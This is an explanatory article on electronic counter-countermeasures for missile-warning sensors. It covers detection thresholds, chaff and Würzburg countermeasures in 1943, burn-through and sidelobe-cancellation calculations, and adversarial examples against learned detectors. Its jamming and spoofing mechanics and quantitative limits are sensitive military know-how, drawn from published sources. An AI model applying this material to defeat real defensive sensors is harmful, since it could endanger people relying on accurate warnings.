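# Electronic counter-countermeasures and the assurance of learned missile-warning detectors

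## What a warning sensor decides and how it can be deceived

Electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM) are the design features and operating procedures that keep a radar or infrared sensor useful while an enemy tries to blind or fool it. The name comes from the sequence in which one side builds a sensor, the other uses electronic countermeasures (ECM) against it, and the first side then counters those. Radar designers have worked this way since the Second World War. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* notes that the newer name is "electronic protection". Missile-warning sensors particularly need it because both missed missiles and false warnings can do harm. A missed missile leaves people no time to take cover or shoot back, and a false warning may lead a pilot or a government to respond to an attack that isn't happening.

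Engineers used to write a missile-warning sensor's decision rule by hand. They can now fit it to recorded data by machine learning, and whoever accepts the result for service needs reasons to trust it. Two engineering traditions offer some. Military engineers specify and test sensors against an enemy's jammers and decoys. Civilian engineers practise functional safety, which means showing that safety-related electronics will act correctly despite faults. Functional safety standards were developed mainly for breakdowns and design errors, and contain little about deception.

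### How radar and infrared sensors detect a missile

A radar transmits pulses of radio waves and picks up the small part that a missile reflects. The delay of the echo gives the distance, the direction of the antenna gives the angle, and the change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the speed towards or away from the radar. Both the pulse and its echo spread out as they travel, so doubling the distance to the missile cuts the received power to a sixteenth. The transmission can also warn a target that someone is tracking it and reveal the type of radar, as White (2012) points out in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy primer.

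An infrared sensor uses a lens or mirror to focus radiation from warm objects onto a detector. A burning rocket motor radiates strongly, so it appears as a bright spot against a cooler background. Because the sensor transmits nothing, it gives the other side no sign that it is in use. But without an echo to time, a single passive sensor cannot measure distance directly, and it also responds to other hot objects.

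National missile warning means detecting launches across the world, or missiles on their way to a country. Satellites usually detect a missile first because they can see its burning motor from above. Large ground radars find it later, once it has climbed over their horizon. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the United States had just retired the last two satellites of its Defense Support Program, which began in 1970. Their infrared sensors detected missile launches in Iraq in 1991, as well as forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The program's successor is the Space Based Infrared System. *Space Based Infrared System*, a 2023 U.S. Space Force fact sheet, describes two sensors on its high-orbit satellites. One scans the Earth continuously, and the other stares at chosen areas and returns to them quickly. The satellites pick out events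 on board and send them to the ground along with the raw data.

A warning receiver on an aircraft has a narrower job, which is to notice a missile coming at that aircraft, and far less time to do it. White writes that people in Iraq fired shoulder-launched missiles at aircraft from distances of 2 km down to less than 1 km, which leaves a few seconds to detect the missile and respond. The receiver must also cover every direction and reject the many hot sources in a city. Designers therefore look for features that distinguish a missile from its surroundings. A missile is small, and its motor has a characteristic spectrum. On a collision course it stays at a nearly constant bearing while the background moves past, and it brightens fast because halving the distance quadruples the radiation received. White judges that none of these features is enough alone and that better receivers will combine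 them. Development began in the late 1960s, and White reports that few of the many systems entered service.

### A threshold on a noisy measurement

Both kinds of sensor produce a number that measures how strongly something stands out, or how much it resembles a missile. Noise from the receiver's own electronics and from the background always disturbs that number. *Detection Theory*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course reading on radar, reduces the decision to one comparison with a set threshold. The radar declares a target above the threshold and noise below it. The probability of detection, P_D, is the chance that a real target exceeds the threshold, so the probability of a missed detection is 1 − P_D. The probability of false alarm, P_FA, is the chance that noise alone exceeds it.

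O'Donnell, in *Introduction to Radar Systems*, draws these probabilities as areas under two curves. One curve shows how often noise alone produces each voltage, and the other, farther to the right, shows the same for signal plus noise. P_FA is the area under the noise curve to the right of the threshold, and P_D is the corresponding area under the signal-plus-noise curve. Moving the threshold to the right shrinks both areas, and moving it to the left enlarges both. As long as the curves stay fixed, fewer false alarms mean more missed targets, and vice versa.

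A stronger signal relative to the noise separates the curves, so a sensor can detect more targets without raising more false alarms. According to the Air Force Academy, detecting a steady target 90% of the time with one false alarm in a million requires a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 13 decibels, meaning a signal about twenty times as powerful as the noise. A target whose echo fades from one scan to the next needs around 21 decibels, more than a hundred times the noise. A radar can make up some of this by adding echoes together. Summing a hundred pulses with their phases aligned gains 20 decibels, but collecting them takes time, and a warning sensor has little time.

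A false-alarm probability means little unless we know how often the sensor makes the decision. Suppose a warning system judges 5,000 candidate tracks a month. A candidate track is a series of measurements that software has joined because they might come from one moving object. Nearly all of these tracks are fires, aircraft, sunlit clouds or noise. If each harmless candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being mistaken for a missile, the system gives about 6 false warnings a year (5,000 × 12 × 0.0001).

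Moving the threshold changes that number, and how many launches the sensor then misses depends on how well the scores of real launches separate from those of harmless candidates. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless candidates and 5 for real launches. For a threshold T, P_FA = 1 − Φ(T) and P_D = 1 − Φ(T − 5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

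| Threshold T | False-alarm probability | False warnings a year | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 3% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 10% |
| 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 (one in 20 months) | 23% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 (one in 17 years) | 40% |

An owner who finds six false warnings a year intolerable can reduce them to one in 17 years, but the system will then miss two launches in five. That miss rate matters less in a large attack if the misses are independent. With ten missiles launched together, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. But a jammer that hides one missile may well hide its neighbours too, which would make missing all ten more likely.

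How credible a warning is depends on how common launches are. Over a region with 20 launches a year, the system at a threshold of 3.72 reports 18 of them and adds 6 false warnings, so a quarter of its warnings are false. If its purpose is to detect an attack on its own country, which may not come for decades, almost every warning will be false. Crews of national systems have received false warnings on several occasions since 1960. Launches also come in clusters, which yearly averages hide. SBIRS detected over a dozen Iranian missiles aimed at US personnel in Iraq in January 2020, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 13 April 2024 it gave early warning of hundreds of missiles and drones on their way to Israel, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighter Heritage*.

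### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

This arithmetic takes the noise and the candidates as given, but an enemy can use ECM to change them. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, the professional association for electronic warfare, defines ECM as action to degrade or neutralise an opponent's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, and ECCM as the techniques that maintain that use regardless. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook, says ECM aims to make the defence uncertain so that it makes mistakes. By that standard, ECM can succeed without hiding anything completely, because a few seconds of confusion may be enough to let a weapon through. In most of the familiar examples, aircraft use ECM to protect themselves against radars and guided missiles. With a missile-warning sensor, the side that fires the missile has a reason to use it.

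Jamming hides real signals under noise or saturates the receiver. A noise jammer transmits a continuous random signal on the radar's frequency that masks the echo. *Countermeasures* explains that the jamming appears on a traditional radar display as a solid line in the direction of the jammer, so the operator can tell the jammer's bearing but not its distance.

Jamming can harm the imaginary warning system whether its threshold is fixed or follows the noise. Suppose jamming doubles the scatter of all the scores. If the threshold stays at 3.72, the false-alarm probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100, or nearly 1,900 false warnings a year. Many radars guard against this by adjusting the threshold to the noise. In the method O'Donnell describes, constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) thresholding, the radar estimates the noise from the distances just in front of and behind the one under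 test. In the example, CFAR doubles the threshold to 7.44, which keeps the false-alarm probability at 1 in 10,000 but makes the system miss 89% of launches. Even without jamming, the edge of a rain cloud can set off false alarms under CFAR, and a second target nearby can raise the threshold and hide the first.

Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that look real. The standard tool against radar is the digital radio frequency memory, which records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy, so the radar measures a false distance or speed. IEEE calls the technique "deception jamming", and White likewise uses "jammer" for an infrared device that is also a form of spoofing. The device is a flashing lamp or laser on an aircraft, timed so that an approaching missile's tracking circuit gets the aircraft's direction wrong.

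A decoy is a physical object that looks like a target to the sensor. The usual infrared example is the flare, which an aircraft ejects to draw a heat-seeking missile away. White distinguishes the flare, which is a real infrared target, from the flashing lamp, which creates a fictitious one.

A threshold cannot separate a real launch from a good imitation. A false signal with an average score of 5 passes a threshold of 3.72 nine times in ten, exactly as often as a real launch does, and raising the threshold rejects both equally. The defender has to measure a different property that the imitation gets wrong, or make the imitation harder to produce. Changing frequency from pulse to pulse is an ECCM that makes imitation harder, because a jammer or spoofer cannot easily predict the next pulse's frequency. Farina's *Electronic Counter-Countermeasures* classifies such techniques by whether they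 belong to the radar's antenna, transmitter, receiver or signal processing.

### Learned detectors and assurance

A learned detector gets its decision rule from data. In supervised learning, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it, developers give a training algorithm labelled examples, which here would be recordings marked "launch" or "no launch". The algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Developers then test the model, usually before deploying it on unlabelled measurements. The output is typically still a score with a threshold, so the two error rates and the trade-off between them remain. An engineer can explain why a warning receiver looks for a constant bearing, but the training algorithm determines which patterns a learned detector uses, and some of them may be accidents of the recordings.

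An enemy can deceive a learned missile-warning detector with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In NIST's definition, the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance, yet the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, vision models have mistaken altered stop signs for speed-limit signs. The equivalent in missile warning would be a launch whose infrared signal an enemy had changed just enough for the model to classify it as a fire. The signal would not need to closely resemble a real fire, as long as the rule the model had learned classified it as one.

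According to NIST, developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs.

Assurance means documented grounds for believing that a system will do what its makers claim. The central idea in ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), an international standard for the vocabulary of the subject, is the assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2025), came out in December 2025. For the imaginary warning system, the claim might be that it gives no more than about six false warnings a year, and the evidence might be a year of operation with 60,000 candidates and six false warnings. The argument would be statistical and rather weak,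 since six events in one year fit any true average from about 2 to 13. More years of records would narrow the range.

But more records help only if future candidates come from the same mixture of fires, aircraft and noise as past ones. That is a fair assumption about nature, and calculations for random hardware faults in civil functional safety rest on something similar. Work on attacks tends to focus instead on failures that an adversary causes. NIST, for example, covers only these and leaves ordinary inaccuracy outside its scope. A rate of accidental failures is not enough evidence about a sensor that someone is trying to deceive, because an enemy who has found the one signal in a million that the detector gets wrong can send it every time.

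## Chaff and the first anti-jamming devices, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, each side could often see within weeks how the other had reacted to a new device. In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams. The British distorted or imitated the beams, the Germans moved to a new system, and the British countered that one too (USAF Test Pilot School, *Electronic Combat Systems*, 1989). The contest then spread to radar. German gunners used the Würzburg radar to aim through cloud and darkness, and ground controllers used a larger model, the Giant Würzburg, to guide night fighters to individual bombers.

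The Würzburg was an excellent sensor by ordinary standards. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a collection of wartime American magazine articles, reports that it could detect a heavy bomber at 35 km. In a test of a captured set, 80% of the direction readings were within 0.2 degrees. But its crews could use that accuracy only if they knew which echo was the aircraft, and the British had found that chaff was an inexpensive way to make the aircraft's echo hard to identify.

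### How foil imitates a bomber

Chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans Düppel, consists of thin metal strips that an aircraft drops in bundles. A radar pulse makes an electric current run back and forth along each strip, which sends out radio waves of the same frequency. These waves are strongest when the strip is about half a wavelength long. *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a wartime German document, gives the Würzburg's wavelength as 53.6 cm, so the best length was about 27 cm. The British strips were foil stiffened with black paper and measured 30 cm by 1.5 cm, according to The National Interest's *This Crushed Hitler*. Lampblack on the shiny side stopped them glinting in searchlights.

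A rough calculation shows why a small bundle is enough. A half-wavelength strip has a radar cross-section (its apparent size on radar) of about 0.15λ², averaged over all orientations, where λ is the wavelength. At 53.6 cm that comes to 0.043 square metres. A bundle of 2,000 strips that spread out without clumping would therefore have a cross-section of about 86 square metres, comparable to that of a large bomber. The strips also fall slowly, so the false echo remains for minutes after the aircraft has flown on.

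The USAF Test Pilot School says that each bomber over Hamburg dropped one such bundle a minute, and that the result looked like about 12,000 aircraft. With 791 bombers in the raid, that figure is about right if each bundle looked like a bomber for 15 minutes (791 × 15 ≈ 11,900). A single bundle acts as a decoy, but thousands together also jam the radar because their echoes merge into a bright mass that hides the real aircraft.

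### Why both sides held it back

Anyone who picked up the strips could measure them and cut copies, so each side feared that the other would use its own invention against it. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, traces the delay in London. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would affect the radars carried by night fighters as well as those that aimed guns. The Chiefs withdrew their permission in case German bombers used it against British fighters.

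The secret was already leaking, with gossip about Window throughout the Royal Air Force and a cartoon inspired by it in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Opponents of Window still prevailed at a meeting that November. When the question came up again in April 1943, factories were making too little Window, and in the wrong size.

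Churchill took responsibility for the decision to use Window on 15 July 1943. The Chiefs of Staff told the same meeting that Window could have saved 286 bombers since 1 April, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. That is exactly a third of the 858 bombers lost in that time, so the estimate seems to rest on an earlier forecast that Window would prevent one loss in three. Webster and Frankland criticise a similar forecast because it assumed that German defences would shoot down nothing without radar. Even if the true saving was half as large, using Window from April would have saved about 143 bombers. The German bomber force that the British feared was by then small and badly trained.

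Secrecy held back the German defence as well. *Düppel considerations* shows that German specialists were discussing chaff by early 1942, although they had to restrict any mention of it. A section of the air ministry called for immediate action in October 1942. In January 1943 the test station at Werneuchen suggested using the Doppler effect to tell chaff from aircraft, but six months later the radar crews still had no device that did this.

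By contrast, General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, believed after the war that the British had introduced Window at exactly the right moment, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. If they had used it earlier, he thought, German industry could probably have built large numbers of radars immune to it, but by July 1943 it had no capacity to spare. Kammhuber was explaining a defeat, which may have biased his account, and German officials had known of the threat for at least nine months without fielding a remedy. But an actual attack might have led them to give the problem a priority that they did not give it in response to memoranda.

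### Hamburg, July 1943

Before Window, Bomber Command's losses were becoming hard to sustain. *The Bomber War*, part of the Canadian official history, puts them at 5.4% of the aircraft sent on major raids in June 1943. At that rate, a crew had about a one-in-five chance of surviving thirty raids.

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers flew to Hamburg and 12 failed to return. In the previous six heavy raids on the city, the British had lost 6.1% of their bombers, and at that rate about 48 would have been lost that night. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and other evidence points to Window as the cause. The British overheard confused German pilots and controllers on the radio, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. Two days later the Air Ministry calculated that Window had saved 78 aircraft, but the percentages in its calculation imply about 36.

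The advantage soon shrank, as the loss rates for the following weeks show.

| Night in 1943 | Target | Bombers sent | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six heavy raids before Window | Hamburg | – | 6.1% |
| 24 July | Hamburg | 791 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | Hamburg | 787 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 777 | 3.5% |
| 2 August | Hamburg | 740 | 4.0% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 622 | 7.6% |
| 3 September | Berlin | 320 | 6.3% |

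Some of the rise had other causes. The bombers flew through violent thunderstorms on 2 August, and Berlin lies much deeper in Germany than Hamburg, which gave fighters more time to find them. But the Germans had also changed their methods. Their controllers had been guiding each fighter to one bomber, which required a radar to follow that bomber. Chaff could hide a bomber within the stream, but controllers could still tell where the stream as a whole was going. By 27 July they were broadcasting a running commentary on its course and height, and pilots searched for targets by eye.

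Other pilots flew single-engined fighters without radar and looked for bombers silhouetted against the fires and searchlights over a city. The Germans called this method Wild Boar and had begun trying it at the start of July, before they encountered Window. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* describes how the Germans also dropped parachute flares above the bombers over Berlin. These methods worked best in good visibility, but the Germans could expand them at once because the methods required no new electronics.

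Window protected only aircraft that stayed in the cloud. When 273 aircraft attacked Remscheid on 30 July, the 87 Stirling bombers tended to fall behind schedule, and 8 of them were lost, compared with 7 of the other 186 aircraft. The Stirling was a poorer aircraft than the Lancaster, so lateness may not explain the whole difference, but Webster and Frankland think the stragglers probably lacked proper cover.

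The British had worried for more than a year that Germany would retaliate with chaff. In the first known case, at Bizerte in Tunisia on 6 September, chaff made fewer than 50 German aircraft appear as more than 200 on Allied warning radars. But Webster and Frankland judge that the Germans never made much effective use of chaff against England or in the Mediterranean.

### Telling an aircraft from chaff

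German engineers demonstrated a version of Würzlaus, their first electronic remedy for chaff, on 10 August, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid. It used the difference in speed between a bomber and a drifting strip to tell their echoes apart. The Doppler shift of an echo is 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed directly towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At the Würzburg's wavelength, a bomber approaching at 200 mph shifts the frequency by about 330 cycles a second, while a strip hanging in still air barely shifts it.

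The radar transmitted at about 560 million cycles a second, so measuring such a small shift required a stable reference. An ordinary Würzburg could not provide one because each pulse started at a random point in the wave's cycle. Würzlaus added a small oscillator that kept the pulses in step, so the receiver could compare successive echoes. Echoes from a stationary strip all arrived at the same point in the cycle. An approaching bomber moved closer between pulses, so its echoes arrived at slightly different points, which marked it as a moving target.

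Naval Gazing's *Electronic Warfare Part 3* (2018), a post on a blog about naval history, says that Würzlaus screened out anything moving at less than 13 mph relative to the radar. That created two weaknesses:

- **Wind:** Chaff drifts with the air, and once the wind carried it towards or away from the radar at more than 13 mph, it returned to the screen. Winds at bombing height are often much stronger than that.
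- **Crossing aircraft:** A bomber flying at right angles to the line of sight has no speed towards or away from the radar, so Würzlaus removed it together with the chaff. At 200 mph this happened within about four degrees of a right angle. Every aircraft that flies straight past a gun passes through that angle at its closest point.

A second device, Nürnberg, distinguished bombers from chaff by their propellers rather than their speed. Turning propellers make an aircraft's echo rapidly stronger and weaker, and engineers converted those variations into sound. The operator selected an echo and listened for the rustling noise of a bomber, since a cloud of chaff was silent. Wind did not affect the result, but the operator had to judge one echo at a time while hundreds of bombers passed overhead. The German document lists Nürnberg and an improved Würzlaus under 11 September, seven weeks after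 Hamburg.

Both devices also reduced the radar's detection range, and Allied analysts at first thought this made them ineffective. The analysts changed their minds after prisoners captured in Normandy in 1944 called the modifications valuable, and after finding that nearly all the small Würzburgs of the latest type around Cherbourg had some or all of them. This suggests that crews preferred a shorter range to a screen full of chaff, though it does not measure how many more bombers they hit.

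### Changing frequency

The third German remedy was to move the radars to other frequencies. Strips cut for one wavelength reflect less well at another, and a jamming transmitter has no effect on a radar outside its band. The Würzburgs had originally operated within a band 10 megahertz wide, and under the code name Wismar the Germans spread them over more than 100 megahertz. The work was difficult because the original designers had tried to make their frequency as stable as possible.

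The Allies responded by changing how they used Carpet, an airborne transmitter that jammed the Würzburg with noise. At first, crews tuned their Carpets before take-off so that the formation as a whole covered the entire band. This method, called barrage jamming, became inadequate once the band was ten times as wide. The Allies then adopted spot jamming, in which an operator on the aircraft used a search receiver to find the strongest Würzburg signals and tuned three Carpets to them. If a radar changed frequency, the operator could follow it.

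One American bomb group lost 2.55% of its aircraft to anti-aircraft fire in July 1944 and 0.4% in August, after it adopted spot jamming. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* includes its editor's doubt that the comparison is valid, because Germany's situation changed drastically that summer. Two months of data from one group would be weak evidence in any case.

DESIDOC's *Electronic Warfare* (1988), a primer from India's defence ministry, depicts such exchanges as a ladder with no top rung. It says designers can settle the features of such equipment only when they know or can anticipate what the enemy has, and can measure its performance only against real or simulated enemy equipment. A test of the Würzburg against a lone, cooperative aircraft could be perfectly accurate and still give no warning of what would happen at Hamburg. RAND, an American research institute, has since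 used the wartime history as a guide for AI.

### Gain control and a steady rate of false alarms

Allied engineers worked on the receiver. A very strong echo from chaff can drive a receiver to its maximum output, so an aircraft's echo adds nothing visible. Reducing the amplification, or gain, brings the signal back within range, but reducing it everywhere would also remove weak echoes from clear parts of the sky.

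Instantaneous automatic volume control reduced the gain only when an echo lasted longer than the radar's pulse. If a radar sends 2-microsecond pulses, an aircraft returns an echo of about the same length, while a cloud of chaff 3 km deep returns one lasting more than 20 microseconds. The circuit set the gain according to the strength of the signal received one pulse length earlier. An aircraft's echo therefore ended before the gain fell, but the circuit suppressed a cloud's echo behind its front edge. It also weakened the echo of any aircraft inside the cloud, and it did not suppress an isolated bundle of chaff, whose echo was as short as an aircraft's.

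Naval Gazing describes a related technique that adjusted the gain of the whole radar to keep the number of false alarms constant. This was an early form of CFAR processing. As noise rose, the circuit reduced the gain, which had the same effect as raising a threshold. The screen stayed readable, but the weakest real echoes disappeared.

The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the target's distance. If jamming raises the total noise power at the receiver a hundredfold, an echo must be a hundred times as strong to stand out equally well, so the target must come closer by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. A radar that could detect a bomber at 35 km would now detect it only at 11 km. The number of false alarms on the screen would not change, so the operator could not tell from it that the radar had lost two-thirds of its range.

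## How radar was designed against jammers, 1945 to the 1990s

Wartime engineers mostly designed defences against jammers they had already encountered. After 1945, radar designers tried to calculate in advance how much jamming a new radar could withstand. The question became more pressing once radars guided missiles as well as guns. The Soviet SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that relies on a ground radar, first appeared in Vietnam in 1965, according to DRDO, India's defence research organisation. *With Waveforms and Wits*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American fighters began to carry jamming pods routinely in that decade and later carried pods that changed frequency automatically.

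*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for US Navy test pilots, lists more than fifty ECCM techniques. According to the book, early jammers transmitted noise, but as their designers became more skilled they moved to spoofing, which needs much less power. When radar designers learned to reject false signals, the emphasis shifted back to noise. Most changes to a radar do not affect noise jamming, which requires little more than the radar's location and approximate frequency, whereas spoofing depends on imitating the radar's pulses in detail, and the radar designer can change each of those details.

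### The burn-through calculation

The basic calculation compares the power of the jamming with the power of the echo when both reach the radar. Take an aircraft that carries its own jammer at a distance R. The radar transmits a power Pt through an antenna with a gain Gt, which is the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in the direction it faces. By the time the pulse reaches the aircraft it has spread over a sphere of area 4πR². The aircraft reflects part of it, and the echo spreads over a second sphere of the same size on the way back. If σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section and A is the area over which the radar's antenna collects power, the received echo is

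S = Pt Gt σ A / (4πR²)²

The jamming makes only the return journey. The jammer transmits a power Pj through an antenna of gain Gj, and spreads it over a band of frequencies Bj. The radar's receiver accepts only a band Br, so if the jammer's band is wider, a fraction Br/Bj of the noise gets in:

J = (Pj Gj A / 4πR²) × (Br/Bj)

Dividing one by the other gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

J/S = (Pj Gj 4πR² / Pt Gt σ) × (Br/Bj)

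RF Cafe's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* derives the same ratio without the bandwidth term. Masters accounts for bandwidth by counting only the jammer's power inside the receiver's band.

The ratio is proportional to R², so it falls as the aircraft approaches. The burn-through range is the distance at which the ratio has fallen to T, the highest value at which the radar can still detect the aircraft. This range equals the square root of T Pt Gt σ Bj / (4π Pj Gj Br).

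Suppose the radar transmits 100 kW through an antenna with a gain of 35 decibels (about 3,160) and has a bandwidth of 1 MHz. The aircraft has a cross-section of 5 square metres, and its jammer has an effective power Pj Gj of 1 kW. The radar can detect the aircraft as long as the jamming is no stronger than the echo, so T is 1. If the jammer concentrates its noise on the radar's 1 MHz, burn-through comes at about 355 m, which is useless because a fast jet covers that distance in a second or two. If the radar can operate anywhere in a band of 100 MHz and the jammer has to cover all of it, only a hundredth of the noise enters the receiver. The ratio of jamming to echo falls by 20 decibels, and burn-through comes at about 3.5 km, ten times as far.

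| Band the jammer covers | Burn-through if the radar tolerates J/S = 1 | Burn-through if it tolerates J/S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 355 m | 1.1 km |
| 10 MHz | 1.1 km | 3.5 km |
| 100 MHz | 3.5 km | 11 km |

The jamming-to-signal ratio a radar can tolerate depends on its signal processing. Adding echoes in phase strengthens the signal relative to the noise, because random noise does not add up in step from pulse to pulse. Reliable detection of a steady target takes a signal about twenty times as strong as the noise, so a radar that tolerates a ratio of 1 must be adding about twenty echoes in phase. Tolerating a ratio of 10 would take about two hundred.

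The jammer has a large advantage because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's must travel to the target and back. In RF Cafe's worked example, the radar has an effective power of 100 million watts and the jammer, after cable losses, about a third of a watt. At 31 km the jamming is still about four times as strong as the echo from an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 9 square metres. Whether that hides the aircraft depends on how much jamming the radar can tolerate. A radar that needs an echo at least as strong as the jamming would not detect the aircraft until it was 15 km away, while one that can tolerate jamming ten times as strong as the echo would detect it at 48 km.

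According to RF Cafe, each kind of jamming needs a certain jamming-to-signal ratio to work against a given radar, and more power beyond that rarely helps at the same distance. Very strong jamming can even trigger the radar's processor to ignore the signal or switch to a special anti-jamming mode.

### Changing frequency

Frequency agility, or changing frequency unpredictably from pulse to pulse, counters spot jamming. It works particularly well against a jammer on the target because the echo leaves the aircraft at the same moment the pulse arrives. By the time the jammer has measured the new frequency, most of the echo is already on its way back. The jammer can avoid this by covering the whole band, but it then loses the 20 decibels in the example.

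Frequency agility can also help with targets whose echoes fade, because an echo that is weak at one frequency may be strong at another. ElAyadi and Ibrahim (1999), in *A Global Approach to Objective Evaluation and Comparison of Potential Performances*, put the saving at 7 decibels if successive pulses are far enough apart in frequency.

But a radar that changes frequency with every pulse can no longer simply add echoes in phase, or compare their phases to pick out moving targets as the German Würzlaus did. Masters describes a compromise in which the radar sends a group of pulses on one frequency before moving to another, though this gives a jammer time to retune to the radar's new frequency.

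ElAyadi and Ibrahim estimate how much protection a radar still gets from changing frequency when the jammer can follow it. Suppose the radar has n separate frequencies, stays on each for a time t, and faces a jammer that needs a time d to find it again. The jammer spreads its power across the whole band while it searches, then concentrates it on the radar's frequency. They put the radar's advantage at n(d/t) + 1 − d/t. With 100 frequencies, groups of pulses lasting 20 milliseconds and a jammer that retunes in 1 millisecond, the advantage drops from 100 to about 6, which shortens the burn-through range from 3.5 km to roughly 870 m.

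Even that is optimistic for many radars, because it holds only if the radar can identify the pulses that escaped the concentrated jamming and give them more weight. If it adds twenty pulses with equal weight and nineteen of them contain the full jamming, it gains about 5%.

An enemy can also record the radar's signals over a long period and learn the order in which it changes frequency. Once the jammer can predict the next frequency, frequency agility does not protect the radar until someone changes the order.

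### Jamming through the sidelobes

An antenna is most sensitive in the direction it faces, but it also picks up weaker signals from other directions, through what engineers call its sidelobes. An aircraft can therefore stay far away, outside the range of the defender's missiles, and use a powerful jammer to hide other aircraft in a different direction. For such a stand-off jammer at a distance Rj, the ratio becomes

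J/S = (Pj Gj 4πR⁴ / Pt Gt σ Rj²) × (Gs/Gr) × (Br/Bj)

where Gr is the gain of the radar's receiving antenna towards the target and Gs is its gain towards the jammer.

Suppose the radar in the example has sidelobes a thousand times less sensitive than its main beam and faces a jammer 100 km away, with an effective power of 100 kW matched to the radar's 1 MHz band. It can detect the incoming aircraft at about 10.6 km. Removing 99% of the jamming that enters through the sidelobes, a reduction of 20 decibels, would increase the range by a factor of 3.2, to 33 km. The same reduction increased the range tenfold against a jammer on the target. The gain is smaller here because the stand-off jammer stays where it is instead of approaching with the target, so the full fourth-power law for echoes applies.

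Sidelobe blanking deals with false pulses that enter this way. The radar has a second, smaller antenna, the guard antenna, which receives about equally well from all directions. Its designers make it more sensitive than the main antenna's sidelobes but less sensitive than its main beam. A real echo in the main beam is therefore stronger in the main antenna, and a pulse from the side is stronger in the guard. The receiver compares the two and discards any pulse that is stronger in the guard. (Masters calls this "sidelobe cancellation", a name most engineers now keep for the technique described next.)

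Blanking works against short pulses because the receiver ignores its input only during each pulse. If a spoofer sends a hundred 1-microsecond pulses every millisecond, the radar loses a tenth of its listening time and may miss any target whose echo arrives while the receiver is blanked. Continuous noise from the side would make the receiver blank all its input, including real echoes.

Designers therefore use adaptive sidelobe cancellation against noise. Instead of discarding the signal, the radar subtracts the jamming from it. An auxiliary antenna picks up the jamming with hardly any echo in it. The processor multiplies that signal by a weight w, which adjusts its strength and phase, and subtracts the result from the main antenna's signal:

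output = m − w a

Here m is the signal in the main antenna and a is the signal in the auxiliary one. The processor continually adjusts w to minimize the average output power. Since the echo is brief and mostly absent from the auxiliary signal, this removes the jamming and leaves the echo largely intact. In effect, the antenna system becomes insensitive in the direction of the jammer.

The jamming has to look almost identical in both channels. If the jamming in one channel has correlation ρ with the jamming in the other, 1 − ρ² of its power remains after cancellation. A correlation of 0.995 leaves 1%, a reduction of 20 decibels, and a 30-decibel reduction takes a correlation of 0.9995. Small differences between the two receivers can prevent such a close match. Each auxiliary antenna can cancel only about one source of jamming, so several jammers in different places, or one jammer whose signal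 also reflects off hills, can use up all the auxiliaries. An enemy can also switch jammers on and off in turn so that the weights are always slightly out of date.

Neither technique helps when the jammer is in the main beam. In that direction the radar in the example would not detect an aircraft until it was 1.9 km away. Cancelling the jamming there would cancel the echo too, because both come from the same place.

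### Measuring direction from one pulse

A radar that aims a gun or missile has to follow one target's direction closely. Many early tracking radars did this by conical scan. The antenna points its beam slightly to one side and rotates it, so the beam traces a narrow cone around a centre line. A target on the centre line returns a steady echo. If the target moves off the line, the echo strengthens and weakens once per rotation, and the timing of the peak shows which way the antenna should turn.

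A jammer can exploit this because it receives the same rising and falling signal. Masters describes the inverse-gain repeater, which sends back strong pulses when the radar's beam points away from the aircraft and sends nothing when the beam points at it. The peak then arrives half a rotation late, so the antenna turns the wrong way.

One remedy is to keep the transmitted beam still and scan only when receiving. The jammer can no longer observe the rotation, but it can vary its signal at a range of likely rates and disrupt the tracking for a while whenever it passes through the right one.

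Monopulse tracking removes the rotation. The antenna receives each echo in several beams at once, for example one pointing slightly left and one slightly right. If the echo's strengths in these two beams are L and R, the radar steers by (L − R)/(L + R). A jammer that makes its pulse ten times as strong multiplies both L and R by ten, which leaves the quotient unchanged. Changing the strength from one pulse to the next therefore no longer affects the measured direction.

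Noise from a jammer on the target may even help a monopulse radar find the target's direction, since it provides a strong signal to follow. The radar still cannot measure the distance, but two radars in different places can find it by triangulation. Masters also mentions missiles that home on the jamming.

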